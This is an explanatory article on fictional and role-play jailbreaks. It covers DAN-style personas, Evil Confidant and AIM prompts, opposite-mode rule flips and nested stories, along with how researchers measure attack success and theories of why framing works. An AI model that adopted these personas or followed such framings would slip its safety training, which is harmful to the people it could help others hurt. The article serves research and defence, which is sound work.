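# Fictional and role-play jailbreaks of language models

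## What a fictional or role-play jailbreak is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write by predicting the next piece of a text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A fictional or role-play jailbreak does this through make-believe. The user may present the request as part of a story, script, game or other invented work (fictional framing), or ask the model to answer as a character with its own traits and values (persona framing). "Evil alignment" is an informal label for cases where the character's or scenario's stated values are the reverse of those the developer trained into the model.

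### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they feed a neural network text from across the internet, often several terabytes of it, and adjust the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its predictions fit that text. The Science News article *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* compares this amount to millions of novels. Much of the text is fiction, so the network learns to continue a fictional poisoner's monologue as well as a repair manual. It needs further training to become a chatbot. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that a model at this point would produce plausible internet content, much of it inappropriate.

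Next, in instruction training, developers show the model example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Safety training teaches it which requests to refuse and how. Developers ask the model dangerous questions, and when it answers one badly, they adjust its parameters to make such an answer less likely. This changes what the model tends to write but leaves most of its knowledge in place. "It's not as if you're removing the information about how to build bombs," Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, told Science News.

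The helpful assistant is itself a kind of role, so a persona framing asks a model that already plays one part to play another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, notes that a language model can continue any text, but that OpenAI fine-tunes its own models on conversations in which they play the assistant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its assistant more as a character. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to laying down strict rules.

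A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, some of which carry more authority than others. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. When they conflict, system messages override developer messages, which override user messages, and some fixed rules rank above all messages. Anthropic also separates operators, who build on its models, from users. "System prompt" is the common term for the standing instructions that a company places before the conversation, often hidden from the user.

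A refusal is a reply that declines a request. In December 2022, the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT for ideas for crimes. It replied that it could not do that and that crime is against the law, and suggested he talk to a trusted friend or seek professional help. *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) presents this reply as the start of a game whose goal is to get the list of crimes anyway.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and altered weights

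Fortune (2023) traced the word "jailbreak" to the ways people get around iPhone restrictions to add their own apps. For language models, the narrow sense covers only prompts, while the wide sense also includes changes to the model's weights (its parameters). MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques for security teams, uses the wide sense and lists role play and fictionalisation among the common prompting strategies. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals requires a copy of the weights and produces a different model that no longer refuses anybody. A fictional jailbreak requires only the text box, leaves the model unchanged and has to work again in each new conversation.

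Prompt injection is another related attack, and Willison (2024) complained that people often confuse it with jailbreaking. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. For example, a stranger might hide an instruction in a document so that when a user asks their email assistant for a summary, it forwards their private messages. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker and is trying to get around the model's own training.

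### The poisoner in the thriller

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a woman poisons her uncle at dinner. The scene may need her motive, the way she watches his glass, his small talk, and some sense that she knows what she is doing, but it doesn't need the name of a poison that would work, the dose, or how to get it. If the model includes those details too, anyone can copy them out of the story and use them as easily as instructions from a manual.

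Depicting harm is different from supplying operational detail. A depiction conveys that something terrible happens, what it is like and what comes of it, while operational detail would help a person do it. What matters is what a reader could do with the text, regardless of why someone asked for it. A novelist and a poisoner may type the same words, and the model cannot check which of them wrote the request.

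OpenAI draws the line in much these terms. The *Model Spec* bars detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities regardless of context. Its example is methamphetamine: the model may give a general overview of the drug, its components and its dangers, but no quantities, temperatures or durations. For gore and erotica the company set a looser rule, with exceptions for artistic, historical and scientific contexts among others. A fictional setting can therefore be a good reason to write a bloody scene, and is never a reason to write a working procedure. (OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026; the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and candour about what a model can do.)

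Many requests fall between overview and procedure. A thriller writer may reasonably want more detail than a general overview gives, and a conversation can move from one to the other in small steps. The distinction is also little help when the text itself is harmful. For example, OpenAI's rules disallow a recruiting pamphlet for a terrorist group, even with a disclaimer, though such a pamphlet may contain no instructions.

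### Early tricks and the DAN persona, 2022–2023

Role-play attacks are slightly older than ChatGPT. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models in conversation, a practice known as red teaming, and collected 38,961 attempts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that the company's own staff later tested the models informally and found successful types of attack that were not in the collection. In one, the "roleplay attack", they asked the model to play a malevolent character, and it produced offensive text. The paper describes this as exploiting the model's helpfulness.

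OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Users got past its safety features in less than a day, according to *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post tested the circulating tricks about a week after the release and found that some had already stopped working. Willison's game dates from the same week, and one of his tips was to use the villains of a novel as the pretext.

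The best-known trick appeared on Reddit that December. A 22-year-old college student, identified only as Walker in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), had seen other users make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". He asked it to be DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character free of the usual rules. As DAN, it gave opinions on Hitler, said the CIA killed Kennedy and gave a date and time for the arrival of runaway AI. Most of what users reported was similarly offensive or silly text rather than operational detail. Walker told the newspaper that, unlike others, he had not been trying to turn ChatGPT evil.

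Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected that OpenAI was responsible, though the company declined to comment, and they posted reworded, numbered versions. DAN 5.0, posted on 4 February 2023, added a game in which the character lost points for refusing. DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM followed on 7 February. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* likened the exchange to an arms race. When Vice's reporters tried the persona, ChatGPT agreed to be DAN but, still in character, refused to say the worst word it knew. A prompt's success on ChatGPT in early 2023 does not show whether it would work on the leading models of 2026, which have to be assessed through recent audits.

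### How researchers measure success

A screenshot shows that a jailbreak worked once, but not how often it works. To measure that, researchers take a set of harmful requests and put each one to the model in the attack's wording. A grader (a person or another model) then decides whether each answer counts as harmful compliance. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the grader finds harmful compliance. The baseline is the rate for the same requests without the attack.

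In an invented example, a team sends a model 100 harmful requests, once each and unaltered, and 4 get a harmful answer, so the baseline is 4%. The team then sets the same requests inside a story, again sending each once, and 31 get a harmful answer. The attack success rate is 31%, and the uplift, the increase that can be credited to the story, is 27 percentage points.

Now suppose the team tried the story ten times on each request and counted the request as a success if any try worked. If a plain request has an independent 4% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. The story's 31% is therefore no improvement over asking plainly ten times.

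A chatbot normally picks its words with some randomness, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model whose weights are public. None succeeded on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times at ordinary settings, their strictest grader counted at least one answer as a success for half of the requests. The researchers also read the answers themselves, informally, and put the figure at about 42%.

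The choice of grader matters as much as the number of tries. The same study tested a science-fiction template with a story nested several layers deep on three small open-weight models, taking one answer per request, and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier assigns a risk score. A language model follows a written rubric that gives refusals zero and other answers marks for being specific and convincing. Each cell in the table shows the result for the plain request, followed by the result for the story.

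| Model | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 30% |
| Vicuna-7B | 30% → 78% | 4% → 0% | 24% → 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% → 72% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% |

Depending on the grader, adding the story raises the measured attack success rate on Vicuna-7B by 48 percentage points, raises it by 8, or lowers it. The 8-point difference amounts to four requests out of 50, and the researchers claim no statistical significance for any of the differences. They had no independent labels for the individual answers, so they don't say which grader is right. They suggest that the classifier may respond differently to narrative, which would be a serious fault in a tool for studying fictional jailbreaks.

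Comparing automated graders with human labels gives some idea of how large their errors are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six graders on two sets of answers that people had already judged. One set holds 330 replies to jailbreak attempts. None is a refusal, but the human labels mark only 73 as successful jailbreaks. A grader that checked only for refusals would have counted all 330 as successes. JailbreakBench's more careful grader, which uses a language model to give a single overall verdict, had a precision of 64.7% on this set, so roughly one in three of the replies it marked as successes was a failure by the human labels. The best performer, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and checks which of them the answer resolves. Its false positive rate was 3.9% on this set and 5.8% on the other. The JADES team built the other set,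 so the grader's lead on the first is better evidence of its accuracy.

Graders also differ in how they score fiction. Under JailbreakRadar's criteria, as Mu describes them, indirect, incomplete or fictionalised content counts as a success if it makes useful progress toward the harmful request. Under the rubric in the table, answers must be specific and convincing, and a fluent account of a poison that does not exist might well qualify. Two laboratories that draw the line between depiction and operational detail differently will therefore publish different success rates for the same story.

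Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the general point using concepts from the social sciences. A grader is a stand-in for the criterion researchers care about, and two attack success rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate comparable quantities. Precision alone is not enough, because researchers could define a harmful reply as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and detect such replies perfectly without measuring harm.

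Human judges also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. In Anthropic's red-teaming study, raters scored the success of attacks on a five-point scale, and their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.49 when the scale was reduced to yes or no. The researchers were not sure that the crowdworkers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge answers to requests about bombs or drugs.

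## The kinds of framing found in collected prompts

Much of what researchers know about the framings people use comes from prompts that users posted online in 2023 for others to copy. Two studies from that year sorted such prompts into categories. One team read 78 of them closely, and the other collected about 1,400 and grouped them by computer. Both studies describe attacks on ChatGPT in roughly its first year, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers adopted many of their categories.

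### Two collections from 2023

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users posted jailbreaks for ChatGPT and voted on how well they worked. The collection runs from 11 February to 27 April 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide. They then met to settle disagreements, merged some categories, added others and sorted the prompts again. This procedure, known as open coding, produced ten patterns in three broad types.

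The first type, "pretending", changes the setting of the conversation, for instance to a role-playing game, but keeps the forbidden question. "Attention shifting" also changes the task. The user asks the model to continue a text, translate something or work out what a program would print, and the output includes the forbidden answer. "Privilege escalation" is named after the computer security term for gaining access rights one should not have. In these prompts, the user claims to switch off the model's restrictions, often by announcing a special mode.

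Pretending turned up in 76 of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in five (a prompt can belong to several types). Judging by the number of trials the study reports for each pattern, 70 of the prompts asked ChatGPT to play a character and only three asked it to continue a text. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretending is common because it is easy, whereas the other types take some technical knowledge. Personas may also be more common than stories because they are more convenient for other users. Anyone can add any question to a persona prompt, but a story often has to be written around one request, so other people have less reason to copy it.

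Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched much more widely for *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on whether users had tagged a prompt as a jailbreak or bypass, or had posted it somewhere devoted to jailbreaks. As a check, three people each classified a sample of 400 prompts, half of which had been counted as jailbreaks. Their agreement with one another was almost perfect, at 0.925 on Fleiss's kappa, but that figure does not measure how often they agreed with the users' tags.

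To group the jailbreaks, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into each of the others. They linked prompts that were similar enough and ran a clustering algorithm on the resulting network. It found 131 clusters, about nine in ten of which held fewer than nine prompts. The researchers then read the 11 largest and named them.

The earliest and most widespread cluster, "Basic", contains the DAN persona and its close variants, which repeatedly state that the character need not follow the rules. "Advanced" prompts are more elaborate and average 934 tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with 426 for "Basic". "Opposite" prompts set up two roles, one that answers normally and one that contradicts it. "Virtualization" prompts place the attack inside a fictional world. In "Narrative" prompts, the user demands answers in a narrative style, and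 in "Exception" prompts, the user claims that the conversation is exempt from the usual ethics. "Guidelines" prompts replace the developer's instructions with new ones. The other four clusters are "Start Prompt", "Toxic", "Anarchy" and "Fictional".

This method clusters prompts that dozens of people repost with small changes, so it misses a story that somebody wrote once for one purpose. The 11 names therefore describe the prompts that spread, which may be a narrow part of what people tried.

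Shen and colleagues also mapped the prompts by meaning. Most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, many of which asked ChatGPT to play a character. The researchers warn that this makes jailbreaks hard to pick out by meaning alone. A role-play request is therefore weak evidence of bad intent.

### What shared prompts leave out

A collection of posts shows which prompts people chose to share, but it is a poor guide to how often anyone used them or whether they worked. In Shen and colleagues' data, 803 accounts shared jailbreaks, and 79% did so only once. The researchers believe most of these people are amateurs and say that nobody can vouch for their prompts. Commenters often argued about whether a prompt worked. But 28 accounts kept revising prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

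The larger clusters lasted 208 days on average and the small ones 42. The researchers suggest that effective prompts spread further and last longer, which is plausible, but popular prompts don't always work. In their tests, some prompts from the 11 clusters made ChatGPT less compliant. With one "Exception" prompt, it refused to write political campaign emails that it wrote in detail when asked without the prompt.

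Some effective prompts may never reach a collection. "Anarchy" prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach websites, apparently because users had asked one another not to post them publicly, where companies might notice. The choice of sources also affects which prompts are collected. Until August 2023 most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord, but from September more than 75% appeared on websites. The "Narrative" cluster appeared only on one of these websites, FlowGPT, so a researcher who searched only Reddit and Discord would have missed it.

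The two collections also overlap, because Shen and colleagues included 79 prompts from Jailbreak Chat. In *GUARD*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 78 prompts from the same site and re-sorted them by eight characteristics. Similarities between such studies' categories may therefore come partly from their shared source, which stopped updating after May 2023, according to Shen and colleagues. The prompts are also dated. On FlowGPT, where posters had to name the model they were targeting, 90% of jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. Jin and colleagues say that handwritten prompts often work only briefly, because developers find and patch the weaknesses.

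Other researchers have studied the people who write the prompts. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* catalogued 35 techniques by asking people skilled at attacking language models, PsyPost reported. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, based its *Jailbreak Taxonomy* on that study and uses the taxonomy to sort the attacks it receives. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted existing prompts and studied how 92 people with varied expertise wrote new ones. Interviews and user studies can reveal reasons that are not stated in a posted prompt, but they can't show how common each technique is outside the study.

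*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack a small Italian and English model, and collected 1,364 conversations with about three adversarial messages each. These conversations include attacks that build up over several turns, which collections of single prompts miss. But the researchers assigned the tasks, such as getting the model to show gender bias or reveal a hidden word, so the mix of techniques reflects the exercise as well as the students' habits.

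Giarrusso and colleagues used these conversations and earlier classifications to propose seven families of jailbreak. The impersonation and fiction family has three branches: role play, harmless-seeming contexts such as research or a game, and requests inside jokes, stories or imagined scenes. Simulated modes belong to a separate family, still called privilege escalation. The other five cover persuasion, overloading the model with complicated tasks, disguising the text, setting the model's goals against each other, and data poisoning.

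### FAR.AI's 67 techniques

A more recent list comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), an audit of seven commercial models in July 2026 by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The researchers assembled 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and added a few of their own. They rewrote most of them because they expected companies to have patched exact prompts that circulate widely. They treated public sources as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks". On this view, the ideas behind the prompts of 2023 remain usable even if the prompts themselves no longer work.

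The list sorts techniques by the job each one does in an attack:

| Role | Number | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can form an attack by itself | An invented technical document with a part missing |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds to the attack without containing the request | A persona, or an appeal to false authority |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content | Encoding text, or turning it into an image |
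| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first reply | A general request for more detail |

These roles distinguish persona from story, which Liu and colleagues' "pretending" can group together. A persona contains no request of its own, so the request must come from somewhere else, whereas a story can contain it. In the thriller about the poisoned uncle, a scene whose plot depended on the name of a real poison would contain the request. An instruction to narrate the scene as a weary detective would not, and would suit a harmless scene equally well. A single prompt may therefore contain both a persona and a story.

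Only some of the 67 techniques involve fiction. The list also includes code-completion formats, impersonated policies, translation and invented examples of earlier compliance. FAR.AI put the number of valid combinations at more than 100 million, too many to test exhaustively. It included only static techniques because adaptive ones, which rewrite an attack in response to the target's answers, would have cost too much to run across so many requests. FAR.AI calls the list a representative working set, not a complete one, and redacted details of the techniques that succeeded. The list doesn't show how often real users try any of the techniques.

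### Five things a framing can change

The existing schemes sort prompts by several principles at once, including the prompt's wording, its supposed mechanism and its place in the input. Fictional and role-play jailbreaks are simpler to sort by what the framing changes about the conversation: who speaks, whether the events are real, what work is being done, whose rules apply, or how many layers of fiction surround the request. One prompt can change several of these. The table lists the nearest categories in three of the schemes, though the matches are approximate.

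| What changes | Liu and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Character role play | Basic, Opposite | Role play |
| Whether the events are real | Text continuation | Fictional, Narrative, Virtualization | Fictional framing |
| What work is being done | Research experiment | No close match | Benign context framing |
| Whose rules apply | Sudo mode, simulated jailbreaking | Exception, Guidelines | Privilege escalation |
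| How many layers of fiction | None | None | None |

Attackers may ask the model to play a character from television or history, or an invented AI such as DAN. Some choose a persona that suits the harm they want. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a dataset by Shah and colleagues that covers 44 categories of harm and includes several personas likely to help with each, such as an embittered tutor for academic cheating.

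Some prompts put the request in a fictional story or script, so that harmful instructions appear as something a character says or reads. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Hostage Screenplay" Tactic* describes models treating forbidden instructions as something the plot required. The fictional dialogue contained guidance detailed enough for 0DIN to record it as a vulnerability.

Some prompts present the request as part of a job, such as designing a game, producing a film or writing synthetic data (made-up examples for training or testing software). The model can do the job without playing a character. One scenario in *SequentialBreak* (2024) has the model help design a game and its villain. Real studios and software teams make requests like these every day.

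Some prompts claim that different rules apply to the conversation. They may announce a developer mode, cite an invented policy or say that somebody in authority has granted an exception. Such claims need no plot or character, and are often just false statements about the real conversation. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that writers use "privilege escalation" both for getting around a model's refusals and for making an AI agent misuse permissions it already has, such as access to email. A simulated mode is normally an attempt to get around refusals.

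Prompts also differ in how many layers of fiction they use. A character in a story can write another story, and the request may appear in that second story. The nested science-fiction template that Nguyen and colleagues tested works this way. Nesting can vary in depth and be added to any of the other framings, which may be why none of the three schemes has a category for it. Their counts therefore cannot show how common it is.

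### Where "evil alignment" fits

An evil-alignment framing changes who speaks, whose rules apply, or both. It differs from other framings by asking the model to adopt values opposed to its trained ones. DAN is a borderline case, because a character without rules does not necessarily want to do harm. A prompt that asks for a villain's voice is not necessarily a jailbreak either, since a novelist might ask for a murderer's monologue.

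Two of the documented framings are the villainous confidant and the request for a pair of answers. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of why safety training fails, describes Evil Confidant, a prompt from Jailbreak Chat, as role play with instructions to be remorseless and unethical. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025), a paper on automating attacks, includes a template that requests one answer from an "aligned" AI and another from an "unaligned" one.

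The two forms reverse the model's values in different ways. The confidant prompt replaces the assistant with a single character and describes what he is like. The paired form asks for both the ordinary answer and its opposite, so the model has to work out for itself what an unaligned AI would say. Shen and colleagues' "Opposite" cluster also uses two roles, but the second is defined by contradicting the first and need not be evil. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Opposite-Legal Conditional Mode Flip" Tactic* describes a related method that reverses the rules without using a character, by switching the model to an inverted mode that treats forbidden requests as permitted.

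Evil Confidant is prominent partly because of how researchers chose their prompts. *Jailbroken* included it because it ranked first on the website's own "JB score" on 13 April 2023. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) chose it because it still ranked first on 29 November 2023. By then, the site's users had given the most votes to AIM, which simulates a conversation between Niccolò Machiavelli and an amoral character, and the second most to a simulated developer mode. Neither the score nor the vote was a controlled test.

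The label "evil alignment" is much less established than the prompts it describes. It is not among Liu and colleagues' ten patterns, Shen and colleagues' 11 large clusters or Giarrusso and colleagues' seven families. It has no agreed definition, and its origin is unclear. Researchers tend to use narrower names for these prompts, such as "opposite mode" or the title of a particular persona. The word "alignment" can also be misleading, since it usually refers to how developers train a model, and these framings involve no training.

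## Theories of why a fictional frame changes the answer

In 2023 and 2024, researchers offered four main, overlapping explanations for why a model that refuses a plain request may grant it inside a story. The first attributes this to conflicts and gaps in the model's training. The second treats the model as a player of roles, and the third states that idea as a theorem. The fourth holds that training a model to behave well may make it easier to get the model to behave badly.

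### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two ways safety training can fail. They call one "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. To refuse such a prompt, the model would have to ignore a harmless-looking instruction or write something very unlike the text it learned from.

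The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that nobody trained it to refuse. The researchers' clearest example is Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked this weakness because it could not follow requests written in Base64, but the more capable GPT-4 could follow them and answered some that it refused in plain English.

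Both ideas apply to the novelist who wants a poisoning scene. Under competing objectives, two kinds of training favour finishing the murderer's speech, and only safety training favours stopping. The model has learned to follow instructions, and the instruction is to write a convincing scene. It has also learned from many thrillers, in which a murderer who starts to explain her plan rarely stops partway. Under mismatched generalisation, there may be no refusal to outweigh. If safety training consisted mostly of direct questions, a poison that comes up in dinner-table dialogue may resemble them too little to trigger one.

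The two accounts suggest different remedies. If fictional prompts work because safety training left them out, developers can add them. If they work because the model's training objectives compete, more examples may help, but the trade-off remains. The researchers note that OpenAI's published training method for InstructGPT, which they say GPT-4 is based on, explicitly rewarded the model for staying close to its original text predictions. They conclude that making models larger will not remove the conflict.

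Their evidence comes mainly from making small changes to attacks and testing them on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. When a prompt dictated an eager opening for the reply, GPT-4 complied with about seven requests, compared with two when the opening was a neutral greeting. A set of rules that excluded the usual phrases of refusal worked on eight requests, and reversing those rules worked on none. The wording of the instructions clearly mattered, as the theory of competing objectives would predict, though the samples are small and the researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality.

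The role-play results fit mismatched generalisation better. AIM, the prompt built around Machiavelli, succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The researchers found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude seems not to have learned to separate harmful from harmless role play, because it also refused a harmless question inside the same prompts. The training also didn't protect Claude against other kinds of attack, and for each of the 32 requests at least one other attack in the study succeeded.

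The Evil Confidant persona is harder to classify. It failed on every request with both models when sent as a user message, but succeeded on 53% when placed in GPT-4's system prompt. The model may have given more weight to instructions in the system prompt, so they more often overrode its training to refuse, or OpenAI's safety training may have included few examples of villainous personas in system prompts.

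The main weakness of the theory is that the same attack can fit either explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) both give the educational pretext as an example of competing objectives, but it could equally succeed because safety training missed it. An attack's success rate doesn't show which explanation is right. The 2023 researchers had no access to the weights or training data of the models they tested, and they described their confirmation as indirect. In later work on open models, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found that in successful role-play attacks the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request and faded where the answer began. This suggests that the models registered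 the danger but other objectives outweighed refusal.

### The model as a player of roles

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts with the model before safety training, when it only continues text. A developer can turn this model into a chatbot by putting a hidden passage before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then writes what that character would probably say next. Everything the user types adds to the description or overrides it, so the character can become very different from the one the developer wrote. The other characters the model can play come from the novels, screenplays and biographies in its training data.

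Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a script. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot asked to think of an object does not pick one and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, the model has not committed to a single character. At any point many characters fit the conversation so far, some more probable than others, and each new line changes these probabilities. Writers on AI forums had earlier described this by calling the model a simulator and its characters simulacra.

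On this view, a persona prompt changes who is probably speaking, and a story changes what kind of document the model is continuing. A poisoner explaining her method to an accomplice is likely in a thriller and unlikely in a customer-service transcript. According to Shanahan and colleagues, an abusive reply shows that the model can portray disagreeable characters, because its training data records all kinds of human behaviour. The reply doesn't reveal an entity with its own agenda, and on this view the model has no true self for a jailbreak to uncover.

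If the account is right, the choice of character should affect how good an answer is as well as whether the model gives one. Cleo Nardo explored this in a 2023 forum post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Fiction is full of supposed geniuses who make foolish mistakes, so telling a model that a character has an IQ of 9,000 may make her answers worse. She is more likely to invent a gadget than to recite a correct blueprint for one. By the same reasoning, a fictional poisoner might confidently name the wrong poison. A story could then increase the number of answers that look harmful by more than the number that would help a real poisoner. This may be one reason graders disagree so much about fiction.

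The account does not easily explain refusals. If a prompt simply selects a character, Evil Confidant should have worked as a user message, but it did not. Shanahan and colleagues say they focus on the model before fine-tuning, so they do not claim to explain how safety training limits the range of characters it can play.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, extend the idea to trained models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying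 with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play. The behaviour is much the same, but it implies different things about the child's character.

Some of their other observations suggest that safety training affects more than the Assistant persona. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text, and it always changed the subject. In another test, the model had to continue the words of a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless task and a request for help with a mass poisoning. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model it was built from typically assigned the two results about equal probability.

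Marks and colleagues offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. Training may have added something like a content filter that covers every character the model plays, or the model may have preferences of its own that persist whichever character it plays. In either case, a fictional jailbreak that replaced the Assistant with a villain would not necessarily escape the safety training.

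Attacks that use strings of gibberish are also hard for the theory to explain, because a helpful character has no obvious reason to give in to meaningless text. Marks and colleagues suggest that such strings exploit faults in the model and disrupt its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting a story's author drunk might change how a character behaves. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can blame any out-of-character reply on a faulty portrayal.

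### The mixture theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn the idea of many possible characters into mathematics. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. They then write the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

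P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the prior, the share that the ill-behaved component has before anyone types anything. A prompt changes the shares by Bayes' rule. The odds on the ill-behaved component become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

so a prompt that the ill-behaved component would be much more likely to write shifts the model towards it.

Suppose the prior probability of the ill-behaved component is 0.001, so the odds are 1 to 999. Suppose also that each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely under the ill-behaved component as under the well-behaved one, given the sentences before it. Each sentence then doubles the odds, and ten sentences multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The new odds are 1,024 to 999, which is a probability of 1,024/2,023, or about 51%. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a model whose prior is a thousand times smaller.

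| Sentences in the prompt | Probability of the ill-behaved component, prior 0.001 | Probability, prior 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51.2% |

If the bad component is a thousand times rarer, the prompt only needs to be twice as long to reach even odds.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The prior α must be greater than zero. The ill-behaved component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And the two components must remain distinguishable: when the ill-behaved component writes the prompt, each new sentence must on average add more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the odds, however long the prompt already is. Given these, for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. Its length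 in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In the example, doubling the odds corresponds to a β of about 0.69. With a prior of 0.001 and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives about 15 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues also proved versions of their result for more realistic settings. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the length of the prompt an attacker needs by an amount proportional to its own length. Generating several replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only the logarithm of the number of replies to the required length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to write more to overcome them.

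To test the theory, the researchers used Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained to be safe. They could not extract an ill-behaved component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used that instead. When they fed the copy's sentences to the original, it began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to what the fitted formula implied. A standard aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. A similar test used anti-immigration statements. These experiments show that text can shift a safety-trained model towards an attitude, but they did not test whether the model would also give dangerous instructions.

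Real models may not satisfy the assumptions. The equation alone assumes very little, because one can always split a distribution into parts, for example by the source of the training text. The much stronger assumption is that one part misbehaves after every possible prompt. A model might voice a murderer for pages and still avoid naming a workable dose, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided continuing the anthrax instructions. If safety training has that effect on every character, the model may contain no part that misbehaves after every prompt.

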